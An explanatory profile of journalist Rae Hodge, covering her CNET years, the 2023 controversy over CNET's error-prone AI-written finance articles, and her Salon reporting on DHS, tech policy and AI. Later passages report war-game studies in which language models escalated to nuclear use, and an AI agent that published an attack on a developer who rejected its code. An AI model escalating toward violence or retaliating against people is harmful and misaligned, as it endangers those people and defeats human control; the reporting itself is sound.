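# Rae Hodge: A Career in Technology and Science Reporting at CNET and Salon

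## Who is Rae Hodge, and what work came before and during the CNET years?

Rae Hodge is an American journalist who has reported on state politics, privacy software and science. She was a senior editor at CNET, a US technology news and product review website, until January 2023, and later a staff science reporter at the online magazine Salon. Her exit from CNET made news because she sent hundreds of colleagues a farewell email about AI-written content.

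The published outline of Hodge's career is very short. Salon's author page describes more than a decade of "data-driven, investigative coverage" and lists earlier roles with CNET, the Associated Press (AP), NPR, the BBC "and others". It uses the past tense for the Salon job too. The page gives her title at Salon, staff science reporter, but no titles, dates or places for the earlier roles. It also doesn't distinguish staff jobs from freelance work or internships, so the BBC role could have been a year in a newsroom or a single commission. Other sources confirm that she worked for CNET and, in all likelihood, the AP. Salon's biography is the only source for the NPR and BBC roles.

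### Reporting from Kentucky

The AP byline comes from Frankfort, Kentucky's capital. The Associated Press' *Kentucky News Digest*, a list of stories that the agency's Louisville bureau sent to subscribers, credits Rae Hodge with a 680-word report for use on Monday, March 31. The Washington Times ran the story without a reporter's name, and its copy gives the year as 2014 (Associated Press, 2014). Salon lists the AP among Hodge's employers, so this is very probably the same reporter.

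The subject was redistricting, the redrawing of electoral boundaries to follow shifts in population. Kentucky's Supreme Court had thrown out the first set of state legislative maps, and Governor Steve Beshear, a Democrat, called a special session in the summer of 2013 to draw new ones. The majority party in each chamber guided the work. Hodge concluded that the process had produced "political stasis". Republicans still held five of Kentucky's six seats in the US House of Representatives, and each party had strengthened its strongholds in the state legislative chamber it already controlled.

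As evidence, she reported that only two Democratic and two Republican incumbents were due to run against each other, fewer than after earlier redistrictings, and that seven state Senate seats and 38 House seats had no contest in either the primary or the general election. Robert Stivers, the Republican president of the Senate, told her that he and the chamber's Democratic leader had begun discussing the map around January 2013, long before the special session. Steve Voss, a political scientist at the University of Kentucky, told her he thought the Democrats had come out ahead politically, because they kept their House plan while the Republicans lost their first Senate plan.

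The count is the strongest part of the story, since anyone could check it against the list of candidates. The conclusion of stasis is weaker, because Hodge acknowledged that state elections were months away and that local gains and losses were still unclear. Voss also gave her a counterexample to the idea that district maps decide elections. In 2012 the Republican Andy Barr used the coal issue to unseat Ben Chandler in a congressional district that people joked existed to protect Chandler.

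*UofL's DIY journalism grad bootstraps her way to Fulbright award* (2016), a University of Louisville profile, describes a Rae Hodge whose background closely matches the reporter's. She was a 2013 graduate who had worked with faculty to create the university's first degree in political journalism. In 2012 she became the student newspaper's first correspondent in the state capital, covering higher education from Frankfort, and she later edited the paper. An undated staff list from the newspaper, The Louisville Cardinal, names Rae Hodge as editor in chief.

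This graduate is probably the CNET and Salon journalist, though the university mentions none of the employers on Salon's list. The name and the Frankfort reporting match, and the timing fits because the AP story appeared the year after the graduation. Her plans for further training also fit Salon's phrase "data-driven". She had won a Fulbright award, a US government-backed scholarship for study abroad, to take a master's degree in computational journalism at Cardiff University in the United Kingdom from September 2016. The course combined coding with investigative technique and business management, and was meant for future leaders of data-driven news start-ups.

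Hodge described her working methods in an interview that the university published as *I think, therefore I REVEAL*. Before moving to the University of Louisville, she had been a full-time intern at the Legislative Research Commission in Frankfort, where she helped draft legislation, did legal research and learned to analyze the state budget. Asked for the most significant project of her career, she chose an investigation of a powerful person in Kentucky that never ran. She had spent nearly a year collecting data, searching public records, interviewing sources and building timelines. Days before publication, new evidence convinced her that she had been misled and that there was no story. She did not identify the subject, so the account can't be independently checked, but it describes how she investigated in more detail than the AP story does.

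In the same interview, she said she wanted to find out how small news outlets could "keep their lights on" and stay locally owned. If this is the same Hodge, she later faced questions about newsroom ownership and revenue on a much larger scale.

### CNET and its owner

CBS paid $1.8 billion for CNET in 2008 and sold it to Red Ventures for $500 million in 2020, according to The Verge. Red Ventures, a marketing and media company with private-equity backing, also owned Bankrate, CreditCards.com and The Points Guy, sites that earn money when readers sign up for credit cards.

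They earn it through affiliate links, which pay the publisher a fee when a reader follows the link and then buys or signs up for something. A publisher works out what people type into Google when they are close to a purchase, writes pages meant to rank high for those queries (a practice called search engine optimisation, or SEO), and places the links on those pages. The Verge cited trade estimates of around $250 for each credit card sign-up, and a New York Times figure from 2021 of up to $900.

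This matters for anyone who writes product reviews, because their readers are often about to buy. But The Verge's examples come from personal finance. It gave no figures for the security software Hodge reviewed, and nothing in its reporting suggests that fees influenced her findings.

The Verge reported that Hodge was a senior editor when she left CNET, but not when she had joined. A copy of the buying guide *best vpn* (2021) dated May 2021 cites one of her reviews and calls her a CNET "staff writer", so she was there by then. A promotion between 2021 and 2023 would explain the two titles, though the guide may have described her job loosely.

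### Reviewing VPNs

That guide covered virtual private networks, or VPNs. Without a VPN, a person's internet provider can see which sites they connect to, and each site receives the numerical address of their connection. A VPN encrypts the traffic on the user's device and sends it to the VPN company's server, which passes it on. The internet provider can then see only encrypted traffic going to the VPN company, and the site receives the address of the company's server.

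The VPN company, however, now has the position the internet provider used to have. It knows the customer's real IP address and can see where the traffic goes. Buying a VPN for privacy therefore makes sense only if the VPN company deserves more trust than the internet provider.

Hodge reviewed ExpressVPN, which the guide listed as having 160 server locations in 94 countries. She reported a performance loss of less than 2% with the VPN on. Some loss is normal because a VPN encrypts traffic and routes it through another server. A loss under 2% would be hard to notice in ordinary use, though results depend on the connection, the server and the time of day. Reflectiz, a web security company, has the same guide on its site, so Hodge's review was also available outside CNET.

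Reviewers and readers can measure a VPN's speed, but they cannot prove that the company keeps no records of its customers' web activity. CNET took up this problem in *Why you should be skeptical about a VPN's no-logs claims*. Every leading service claims to be a "no-logs" provider, and CNET called this the most persuasive claim a VPN company can make. Some companies respond to doubts by hiring external auditors, or even inviting journalists, to look inside their networks for anything amiss. An inspection is better evidence than an advertisement, but it can only cover the systems the company opens up, on the days when it opens them.

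Others in the field were harsher. The IAPP, an association for privacy professionals, warned in *Your VPN could be a privacy trap* that many services log their users' activity while denying it. It advised looking past a company's marketing to check which country's law governs the company, and whether that country belongs to an international surveillance alliance such as the Five Eyes. The country matters because its authorities can demand any records that exist, whatever the company has promised its customers.

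CNET's security coverage went beyond VPNs. In spring 2020, as the pandemic moved meetings online, the site kept a running timeline of the faults people were finding in the video-calling service Zoom. CNET's *Zoom* recorded a jump from 10 million daily meeting participants in December to 200 million in March. It also covered the built-in features that tracked attendees' attention, the "Zoombombing" in which uninvited people broke into meetings with hateful or pornographic material, and at least three lawsuits against the company. The timeline brought scattered disclosures together so that readers could judge whether they formed a pattern.

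The no-logs article and the Zoom timeline show what CNET published on privacy and security, but neither should be attributed to Hodge without a byline. Another publication does credit her by name with the ExpressVPN review.

### The thinning of CNET's archive

Finding more on CNET's own site has become harder since she left. In the summer of 2023 the company deleted thousands of old articles, according to a Gizmodo report relayed by Slashdot. CNET confirmed that it was removing stories but would not say how many. According to an internal memo, removing or refreshing unhelpful pages signals to Google that the site is "fresh" and deserves a higher place in search results. The factors CNET weighed included an article's age, length and traffic, and how often Google's software visited the page. Danny Sullivan, Google's public liaison for search, disputed the reasoning and said that Google does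 not penalise a site for having old content.

CNET said it also considered historical significance, kept its own copy of each deleted story and sent the story to the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine, a public collection of old web pages. It promised current staff at least ten days' warning before their articles came down, but Hodge had left months earlier, so the promise did not cover her. Gizmodo's report, as Slashdot quoted it, did not identify whose articles were deleted, and it is unknown whether any were hers.

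## Why did Hodge's departure from CNET become news about AI?

Hodge left CNET in the same weeks that readers learned the site had been publishing articles drafted by AI. The Verge obtained her farewell email, which criticized the practice, and quoted it in a long investigation of CNET's owner. The other current and former employees in that story spoke anonymously, so Hodge was the only named critic from inside the newsroom.

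### The articles by "CNET Money Staff"

In November 2022, CNET's personal finance team, CNET Money, began using generative AI (software that produces new text from patterns in its training data) to draft short explainers on basic subjects, such as how the payment service Zelle works. CNET did not announce this publicly. The byline was "CNET Money Staff", and readers had to click on it to find a mention of "automation technology". Frank Landymore of the technology news site Futurism exposed the practice in a report. Roush (2023) summarized that report on January 12 in *CNET is using AI to write stories*.

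In a follow-up that week, Futurism counted 75 such articles. One CNET staffer told the site that they had known nothing about the articles until its first report. CNET then cut the word "Staff" from the byline and changed the description to "created using an AI engine", but readers still had to click to see the description.

Employees disagreed about how much warning they had. One told The Verge that CNET had notified staff in the fall of 2022, after other Red Ventures sites had already run several AI-written stories. Another said the tool "just sort of showed up". Both accounts could be true if CNET gave a low-key notice that many people missed.

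### The farewell email

The Verge published its investigation, by Mia Sato and James Vincent, on January 19. It reported that Hodge had emailed hundreds of co-workers on her last day, and it quoted excerpts from the email but didn't give the date.

The email began with a screenshot of a resignation letter generated by ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot. In the letter, the sender announced the use of AI-generated content and hoped the words would still convey "sincere appreciation" for colleagues. The joke was that people expect a goodbye to be personal.

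Hodge urged her colleagues to ask several Red Ventures executives pointed questions. She wrote that subscribers to a cybersecurity email newsletter were receiving unattributed AI-written content, and that the newsletters contained errors that "could cause direct harm to readers". She also praised her co-workers and warned that their battle for CNET's editorial credibility would continue to be "fought uphill".

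The published excerpts don't include the questions, the executives' names, the newsletter's title or any example of an error. They also give no reason for her departure. A resignation letter, even a joke one, suggests that she quit rather than losing her job in one of CNET's rounds of layoffs, but The Verge did not report that she quit over AI.

Bad security advice can do harm because readers act on it and usually get no sign that it has failed. If a newsletter gives the wrong version number for a software update, a reader who checks a phone against it will think a known hole is closed when it is still open, and may find out only when somebody breaks in. If it says a VPN makes readers anonymous, they may not realize that the VPN company can still see where their traffic goes, which could matter a great deal to someone leaking documents or hiding from a stalker. Email makes this worse because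 a publisher can correct a web page but not the copy in a subscriber's inbox. Both examples are hypothetical, since nobody seems to have published the errors Hodge had in mind.

### How strong is the newsletter charge?

Hodge almost certainly made the charge, since The Verge had the email, but it is harder to establish whether she was right. Red Ventures refused to answer any of The Verge's questions about which AI tools it used, what they produced or how it told readers about them. An unnamed spokesperson instead pointed to a note by CNET's editor-in-chief, Connie Guglielmo.

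No one appears to have independently confirmed the newsletter errors. The Shortcut's *CNET used AI to write articles for a year and a half* repeated the charge a day later, but relied on The Verge. It also suggested that the tool behind the finance articles had written the newsletters, although The Verge had not identified the software.

Hodge covered privacy and security, so she was well placed to recognize bad security advice. Former staff told The Verge that Red Ventures kept its teams so separate, and its workflow so unclear, that they sometimes couldn't tell AI-written stories from those of colleagues. Hodge may have known directly that a machine had written the advice, but the excerpts don't explain how.

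Circumstantial evidence makes her charge plausible, but without a copy of a newsletter it remains an allegation by a knowledgeable insider. Red Ventures used AI text well beyond CNET Money. Kevin Hughes, who ran AI content for its educational websites, wrote on LinkedIn that he used OpenAI's GPT models and another tool across a dozen sites, and he had worked on sites including cyberdegrees.org. At Bankrate, an article from the previous May had switched from a human byline to an AI one with no change to its content.

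### How the finance articles made money

The articles suited Red Ventures' business of earning affiliate fees from pages that ranked high on Google. Someone might search for "Can you buy a gift card with a credit card?", click on CNET's page, and follow one of its links to sign up for a card. The publisher would then collect a fee, estimated at $250 to $900.

The Verge didn't report a signup rate, so suppose that one visitor in a thousand signs up. An article with 10,000 visits would then produce ten signups, worth $2,500 at the lower fee and $9,000 at the higher one. Whether the article is profitable also depends on the cost of writing it. Many minor queries aren't worth answering if an explainer takes a writer a full day, but far more become profitable if software drafts it in minutes and an editor spends half an hour on it.

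The article has to be good enough for Google to keep ranking it. Roush (2023), in *CNET's parent feared Google backlash over AI-produced stories*, relayed a Futurism report that Red Ventures worried Google would notice the poor quality of its AI-produced stories and cut off its traffic. Google said it ranked pages on usefulness, regardless of how publishers produced them.

The human-written finance coverage also had critics. One former CNET employee told The Verge that the Money writers' prose was nearly indistinguishable from the machine's, and that this did "not make it good". A former member of the team argued in Futurism's *CNET Was Treating Staff Like Robots Long Before Publishing AI-Generated Articles* that management had treated its journalists like robots well before it used AI.

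### Wordsmith and the newer AI tool

CNET also used an older kind of automation. Around 9 a.m. Eastern time each day, it published two stories on mortgage and refinance rates, built on the same templates. A former employee told The Verge that Red Ventures had been using a tool called Wordsmith for at least a year and a half, and that staff had nicknamed it "Mortgotron". The Associated Press had announced in 2014 that it would use Wordsmith for short reports on company earnings.

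Template software inserts numbers from a data feed into sentences that a person wrote in advance, following that person's rules for choosing between words such as "rose" and "fell". It will print a wrong number if the feed is wrong, but it can't invent a claim about how mortgages work. A language model, the kind of software behind ChatGPT, builds a passage piece by piece, choosing words that are likely to come next given the text it was trained on. It can therefore write about almost anything, but it can also make errors in fluent prose that gives an editor no sign of them.

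Red Ventures gave staff some details of its newer tool in a call on January 20, Sato reported in *CNET pauses publishing AI-written stories after disclosure controversy*. Lance Davis, the company's vice president of content, said Red Ventures had built the tool itself. Editors could choose which websites and sections of websites it drew data from, and could combine its text with their own writing or reporting.

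On the same call, Guglielmo complained that some writers had conflated this tool with an older one that inserted numbers into rate stories. She was right that the two are different. For example, the year and a half in The Shortcut's headline is the reported age of the older tool, while the AI explainers had been running for about two months. But the difference doesn't settle the complaint about disclosure, because, as Sato noted, the company had not disclosed the older tool either.

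### Errors in the finance articles

The evidence is much better for the finance articles than for the newsletter, because anyone could read them. Futurism's *CNET's Article-Writing AI Is Already Publishing Very Dumb Errors* (2023) checked an explainer on compound interest that Guglielmo herself had highlighted. It found three mistakes:

- The article told readers that $10,000 in a savings account at 3% interest would earn them $10,300 in the first year. It would earn $300. The other $10,000 was already theirs.
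- It described a $25,000 car loan at 4% as costing a flat $1,000 in interest every year. Borrowers normally owe interest only on what they have yet to repay, so the charge falls as they pay the loan down. Over five years of equal monthly payments the interest would come to about $2,600, roughly half of what the article implied.
- It claimed that a one-year certificate of deposit, a savings product that ties money up for a fixed period, compounds only once. Futurism found one from Chase that compounds daily and one from Capital One that compounds monthly.

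CNET corrected all three errors and identified a fourth, about the difference between two ways of quoting an interest rate. Many financially literate readers would have caught the first mistake, but Futurism pointed out that people who need a basic explainer on compound interest are the least able to catch it. Hodge had a similar worry about the newsletter, since people tend to subscribe to security advice because they aren't experts.

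CNET then audited the whole series. By January 25 it had issued corrections on 41 of the 77 articles, or 53%, according to The Verge's *CNET found errors in more than half of its AI-written stories*. That count includes articles in which CNET replaced phrases that were "not entirely original", and others with incomplete company names or vague wording. CNET said that only a small number needed substantial correction. It published no comparable audit of its human-written articles, so the difference in error rates is unknown. Still, these were short pieces on elementary topics, and CNET had told readers that an editor with relevant expertise had fact-checked each one.

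The 77 articles came from CNET Money. The corrections make Hodge's charge about a security newsletter easier to believe, but they don't confirm it.

### CNET's defense and the pause

Guglielmo defended the project in two public notes. In the first, she described it as a test of whether an "AI assist" could help busy reporters and editors (Roush, 2023, *Why CNET is experimenting with AI to write stories*). In the second, published on January 25, she wrote that the 77 stories made up about 1% of what CNET published over the same period, and that editors had produced the outlines first, then expanded and edited the AI's drafts. She argued that such tools could give journalists more time for testing and research, and that AI engines make mistakes just as humans do.

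This defense relied mainly on human editing, and the errors badly weakened it. Keys questioned in *CNET rolls back AI-created articles over errors* whether the promised reviews were happening at all. Guglielmo acknowledged that in a handful of stories, either the editor had not properly used the plagiarism checker or the checker had missed copied language.

Futurism suggested a less damning explanation. Editors who approve one plausible draft after another might lose focus, as people who supervise self-driving cars tend to do when they rarely need to intervene. This guess seems reasonable, but Futurism offered no direct evidence of how CNET's editors worked.

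CNET's leaders told staff on the January 20 call that they were pausing AI-generated stories "for now". Bankrate and CreditCards.com would pause too. "We didn't do it in secret," Guglielmo said of CNET's use of AI. "We did it quietly." Lindsey Turrentine, another CNET executive, declined to answer questions about the tool's training data but promised more information the following week.

The timing doesn't really support crediting Hodge with the pause, even though the call came one day after The Verge published her criticism. Futurism had observed that CNET and Bankrate seemed to have stopped running AI stories as early as Wednesday, January 18, the day before her email became public. Her colleagues may have seen the email earlier, but Futurism's reports and the factual errors were already putting CNET under heavy pressure.

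Guglielmo said that CNET would restart the tool once it was confident in its safeguards. CNET made the disclosure visible without a click, added the human editor's name to the byline and promised better checks for copied text. Christian reported in *CNET Sister Site Restarts AI Articles, Immediately Publishes Idiotic Error* that Bankrate, CNET's sister site, resumed AI articles and promptly published another error.

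### The March 2023 layoffs

On March 2, 2023, Red Ventures laid off about a dozen people at CNET, roughly 10% of the public masthead, according to a staffer's estimate reported in Sato's *CNET is doing big layoffs*. Guglielmo stepped down as editor-in-chief to become senior vice president of AI content strategy. Harrison Dupré's *CNET's Post-AI Layoffs* cited internal correspondence alleging that CNET had cut half of its news and video staff. Both figures could be accurate if most of the cuts fell on a news and video team of about two dozen people. CNET would not say how many people were laid off.

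A spokesperson told Business Insider that the layoffs had nothing to do with "emerging technology". The internal email announcing them partly supports this, since it suggested that the layoffs were meant to focus CNET on subjects where it could win traffic from Google. AI-written explainers had the same purpose, so the layoffs and the AI project may have had a common cause without one leading to the other.

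A former employee had made a similar point to The Verge in January, after several earlier rounds of cuts, saying that everyone at CNET was "more afraid of Red Ventures than they are of AI". In March, Sato reported another reason for that fear. Former staff described multiple instances of pressure to change coverage of companies that advertised with Red Ventures. Sato didn't connect Hodge with these instances, but they fit Hodge's warning about editorial credibility better than anything in the dispute over AI.

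### CNET's later policy and owner, and a case at Ars Technica

In June 2023 CNET adopted a formal AI policy that ruled out stories produced entirely by AI and reserved hands-on product testing for humans, according to The Decoder's *CNET sets new guardrails for AI-generated content* (2023). Despite the policy, Wikipedia's volunteer editors later downgraded CNET as a source, Harrison Dupré (2024) reported.

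Red Ventures sold CNET and its sister site ZDNET to the publisher Ziff Davis in August 2024, according to Roush (2026), in *ZDNET hires Picaro as editor in chief*. Dobler (2026), in *Ziff Davis*, reported that the company was getting 37% fewer visits from Google. That figure is for Ziff Davis rather than CNET alone, but a loss that large would hurt any site that depends on search traffic for affiliate fees.

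AI errors have continued to reach readers of technology news. In 2026, Ars Technica withdrew an article about an AI agent, a program that can act on its own. The agent had published an attack on Scott Shambaugh after its code was rejected. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* reported that the withdrawn article attributed quotes to Shambaugh's blog that he had never written. Benj Edwards, one of the Ars Technica article's two authors, publicly took responsibility. Shambaugh could expose the mistake because he knew what he had written, but subscribers to the newsletter Hodge described would have had no such easy way to spot errors.

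## What did Hodge cover at Salon, and what did the writing say about AI?

Hodge joined Salon within weeks of leaving CNET. Her earliest dated story there ran on March 6, 2023, but Salon's archive of her work lists at least six older items, so she probably started in February or even late January.

It is harder to tell when she left. By June 2026 Salon's main author page used the past tense for her job, although in July an older archive page still had "is a science reporter", presumably because nobody had updated it. The latest firmly dated article that is probably hers ran on February 17, 2024, but she very likely stayed longer. One of the newest picture captions on the main page refers to a proposed ring system around Earth, and in September 2024 geologists made headlines by proposing that Earth once had a ring. If the picture ran with that news, she was still at Salon that fall. Salon doesn't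 give a date or reason for her departure or name a later employer.

Hodge's Salon archive runs to at least 13 pages with about 14 items on each, so she probably wrote more than 150 pieces for the magazine. The pictures with her stories include surgeons, a comet, an African elephant and the International Space Station. They suggest that she covered a wide range of subjects, but their captions don't show what she argued. Her views on AI, surveillance and regulation are drawn here from three pieces: a news report, an opinion column, and an article on AI in war games that is very probably hers. All three concern technology and government power, so they are a poor guide to her science reporting.

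### The Homeland Security interviews

Hodge's March 2023 Salon story, *"Immoral" spy program*, relayed Politico's findings from a trove of internal documents. The Department of Homeland Security had for years run a little-known program to gather intelligence inside the United States on subjects such as drug trafficking and organized crime. Its officials could interview nearly anyone, including people in local jails, federal prisons and immigration detention, without going through their lawyers.

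Interviewers had to say that they worked for DHS, and the prisoner could refuse or stop at any time. Hodge explained that those safeguards might not protect somebody awaiting trial, because a law enforcement officer reportedly had to be present and no rule stopped that officer from telling prosecutors what the prisoner had said. A defendant could therefore damage their own case in an interview their lawyer didn't know about.

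The best evidence came from DHS employees. In a November 2020 email, Robin Taylor, a former regional office head, summarized colleagues' worries that many assignments looked like law enforcement matters and that the office was exploiting a loophole. In an internal survey in April 2021, more than half of 126 respondents said they had alerted managers to inappropriate or illegal activity. Some employees also wanted the office to provide liability insurance, which suggests they feared lawsuits. Hodge also reported that Under Secretary Kenneth Wainstein had told Politico DHS had been addressing employees' concerns since September 2020, and that the department did not immediately respond to Salon.

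The headline was less precise than the story. "Immoral" came from Carrie Bachner, a former DHS liaison to Congress, who had said the program was immoral *if* officials were interviewing people without their lawyers present. "Shady" was one unnamed employee's word for the leadership of the intelligence office, but the headline applied it to the operation. Editors often write headlines, so Hodge may not have chosen the wording. But in her December column she also described a "shady" surveillance program running "unchecked", although her news story had reported that internal concerns led DHS to pause the interviews in 2022. "Surveillance" is also a loose term for voluntary interviews by officials who identify themselves.

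Her broader suspicion of DHS has stronger support. *A New Vision for Domestic Intelligence* (Reynolds and Patel, 2023), a Brennan Center report published three weeks after her story, cited findings by Congress and the department's own general counsel and inspector general that DHS intelligence officers had abused counterterrorism powers to suppress racial justice protests after the murder of George Floyd. A more recent article at Common Dreams, a progressive news site, described how DHS had used hundreds of administrative subpoenas, which don't need a judge's approval, to demand personal information from companies including Google, Reddit and Meta about social media accounts that track or criticize immigration enforcement.

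### The December 2023 column on AI

On December 31, 2023, Salon published Hodge's comic, angry list of the year's worst moments in technology. It shows what she thought, but it offers much weaker evidence for its claims than the DHS story did.

AI came first on the list. Hodge called it the "dominant strain of brain rot" among tech news topics and complained that its "towering philosophical stupidity" had overshadowed more pressing failures. She objected to how much attention it got and how little politicians had achieved, but she did not argue that the technology didn't work. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, had testified to a Senate subcommittee in May, and she thought his "charm offensive" in Congress had succeeded. She thought some lawmakers were well informed and sincerely wanted careful rules. But bills on personal data and copyright seemed to have made no progress, and President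 Biden's executive order on AI didn't "(yet)" seem to have any real force.

Biden had signed the order only two months earlier, and her verdict was a little harsh on its contents. It required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI noted that it also required government oversight of AI in national defense. The order's real weakness was its legal form, since a president can cancel a predecessor's executive order. Hodge's "yet" allowed that the order might still grow teeth, but Donald Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office and less than 15 months after Biden signed it.

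The angriest passage was about deepfakes, realistic images of a person made or altered with AI. Hodge wrote that some sites were offering "bounties" for AI-generated pornography of women users knew. She accused the tech giants of not caring enough that more and more deepfakes were of little girls, and said they were more tenacious about removing links to pirated Disney movies.

The Disney comparison reflected a real gap in the law. Since 1998, US copyright law has given platforms a strong reason to remove pirated material when its owner complains, because they can become liable if they ignore the complaint. Adults depicted in pornographic deepfakes had no comparable federal right in 2023. Children had more protection, at least formally. Federal law banned computer-generated sexual images that were indistinguishable from photographs of real children, and it required companies to report apparent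 child sexual abuse material once they knew of it. Hodge gave no figures on how well companies met the reporting requirement.

The Take It Down Act, which Trump signed in May 2025, closed much of the gap. It criminalizes knowingly publishing intimate images of an identifiable person without consent, including images made with AI. The maximum sentence is two years in prison if the victim is an adult and three if the victim is a child. Since May 2026, platforms have also had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. Civil liberties groups object that people could abuse the short deadline to get lawful material taken down. The law also doesn't stop software from producing the images, and it does little for a victim until somebody publishes or threatens to publish one.

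Hodge had hoped that anger over the sexual targeting of children would create "new cohesion among ideologically diverse groups". It more or less did on this issue, with the House of Representatives passing the bill by 409 votes to 2.

### Gigi Sohn and the Google trial

Two other passages in the column dealt with large companies' power over their regulators and rivals. Biden had nominated Gigi Sohn, a longtime public advocate, to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasting, telephone and internet services. She withdrew on March 7, 2023. According to Axios' *Gigi Sohn withdraws FCC nomination* (2023), her withdrawal followed a concerted effort to turn opinion against her and left the commission deadlocked with two Republicans and two Democrats.

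Hodge wrote that right-wing groups had smeared Sohn in a homophobic campaign while most Democrats did nothing. An advocate quoted in the Benton Institute's *Reactions to the Withdrawal of Gigi Sohn's Nomination to the FCC* had made a similar complaint at the time. The column did not mention Senator Joe Manchin, a West Virginia Democrat who announced his opposition on the day Sohn withdrew, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Biden's pick for FCC commissioner withdraws after lengthy fight for the job* (2023).

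The passage was also out of date. Hodge quoted Sohn's warning that the "2-2 FCC will remain sidelined", but the deadlock had ended in September 2023, when the Senate confirmed another Democrat, Anna Gomez. The delay may still have hurt net neutrality, a set of rules against internet providers blocking or slowing particular websites. The FCC restored the rules in April 2024, but a federal appeals court struck them down in January 2025, relying on a June 2024 Supreme Court ruling that judges should no longer defer to agencies' readings of unclear laws. If the FCC had had a Democratic majority in 2022, the rules might have reached court while judges still deferred.

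In the passage on Google, Hodge wrongly described Microsoft complaining about the company to the US Supreme Court. The case was the Justice Department's antitrust suit over internet search, which Judge Amit Mehta heard in federal district court in Washington. She may have confused it with *Gonzalez v. Google*, a case about platforms' liability for content they recommend, which the Supreme Court heard in 2023.

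Hodge joked that Microsoft wanted to do what Google was accused of doing. The government said that Google had illegally paid Apple billions of dollars to be the default search engine in Apple's Safari browser. Microsoft told the court that it had been ready to spend $15 billion a year to put its own search engine, Bing, there instead. The law treats the two offers differently. A company may usually pay for a default position, as long as it doesn't use the payments to shut out rivals and so protect a monopoly. Google handled about 90% of US searches, while Bing was far too small to face the same charge.

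Mehta ruled in August 2024 that Google had broken the law, so Hodge had the main point right. The remedy he ordered in September 2025 was milder than the government wanted. He barred Google from making exclusive deals and required it to share some search data with competitors, but let it keep its Chrome browser and continue paying for default placement. One of his reasons was that generative AI had changed the course of the case by giving Google new competition.

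### AI and nuclear weapons

On February 17, 2024, seven weeks after the column, Salon (2024) ran an article on military AI under the byline "Staff Reporter". Hodge very probably wrote it, because the caption for its illustration of a mushroom cloud and binary code also appears in Salon's archive of her work.

The article opened with the possibility that military leaders would put AI in charge of weapons. The AI might or might not fire a nuclear missile. It might justify an attack with sound logic or treat the script of *Star Wars* as foreign policy. The article presented this uncertainty as the point of a new study on AI models and war games. It warned of catastrophe if buyers such as the US Air Force rushed into autonomous systems without understanding them.

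The study was almost certainly the one Rivera (2024) summarized in *Escalation Risks from LLMs in Military and Diplomatic Contexts*. The researchers put language models in charge of fictional countries and let them choose actions ranging from negotiation to nuclear attack. One model did explain a decision by reproducing the opening text of *Star Wars*. Semafor's *AI models consistently favor using nuclear weapons in war games* (2024) reported that the five models, from OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, started arms races and escalated to war.

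All five models escalated unpredictably. The most aggressive was the only one not trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and developers train it toward the ones people prefer. Rivera concluded that such training is important for safety. That may be true, but one model without this training is weak evidence for the claim.

Of the three pieces, this article comes closest to AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. It opens with commanders who hand weapons to software they don't understand, whereas researchers who write about loss of control usually mean an AI system that resists people's attempts to correct it or shut it down. The column doesn't discuss alignment or loss of control, and the DHS story isn't about AI.

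Hodge exaggerated when the column touched on nuclear weapons. She wrote that the Pentagon wanted bombs "more powerful than anything we have ever seen", presumably referring to the B61-13, which the Pentagon had announced that October. Outside experts estimate the B61-13's yield at about 360 kilotons, and the United States tested a device roughly 40 times as powerful in 1954.

The war-game findings have held up with newer models. Kenneth Payne of King's College London tested GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash in simulated crises. The models threatened nuclear strikes in 95% of the simulations, according to the university's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026). Each crisis was a dispute between two fictional nuclear powers over, for example, scarce resources or territory (Payne, *Shall we play a game?*, 2026).

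The 95% figure means 20 of the 21 games. The models went beyond threats, and in almost all the games at least one side used battlefield nuclear weapons. Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) reports that when one side did so, the other de-escalated only 25% of the time. The models had eight ways to back down, from "minimal concession" to "complete surrender", but used none of them.

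All three models had received the kind of training that Rivera had stressed was important, so such training evidently doesn't prevent nuclear escalation in a game like this. The two studies used different games, so comparing them can't show whether models became more or less aggressive between 2024 and 2026. The studies also don't establish what a model would do if it believed the missiles were real.

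In November 2024 Biden and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, took one step to address the danger raised in the Salon article. They agreed that AI must never replace human judgment in decisions to launch nuclear weapons. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, saw this as part of a growing international consensus. The principle covers the launch decision itself but doesn't settle how far leaders with only minutes to decide may rely on an AI system's account of what is happening.

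### Was AI a distraction?

Bender (2026) shares Hodge's impatience with AI talk, arguing in *Artificial Intelligence* that people use the term as if it named a coherent set of technologies, when it does not. On this view, a Senate hearing on "AI" can treat chatbots, face recognition and weapons guidance as one thing, though they have different uses and need different rules. That would help explain why Congress spent much of 2023 discussing AI but passed so little legislation on it.

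The column treated AI as a sillier subject that was taking space from serious ones, but by 2026 AI had become part of several of those serious subjects. Hodge was worried about the Pentagon's demand for weapons. *AI Goes to War* (Klare, 2026), an article on automated targeting and autonomous weapons, reports that in July 2025 the Pentagon announced awards of $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Hodge was also worried about Google's monopoly, and AI influenced the judge's decision on how to address it.

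The models have also become too capable to dismiss as a fad. In Payne's games, general-purpose products could play the leader of a nuclear power through an entire crisis. Their choices were alarming, which is a reason for reporters to follow the models more closely.

Part of her complaint still holds despite this reply. DHS doesn't need AI to send a subpoena, and Sohn's opponents didn't need it to defeat her nomination. Hodge also took AI more seriously than the column's insults suggest. She had left CNET warning that AI-written security advice could hurt readers, and her passage on deepfakes depends on the software working well. If the February article is hers, she was soon writing about AI as a possible cause of nuclear war.
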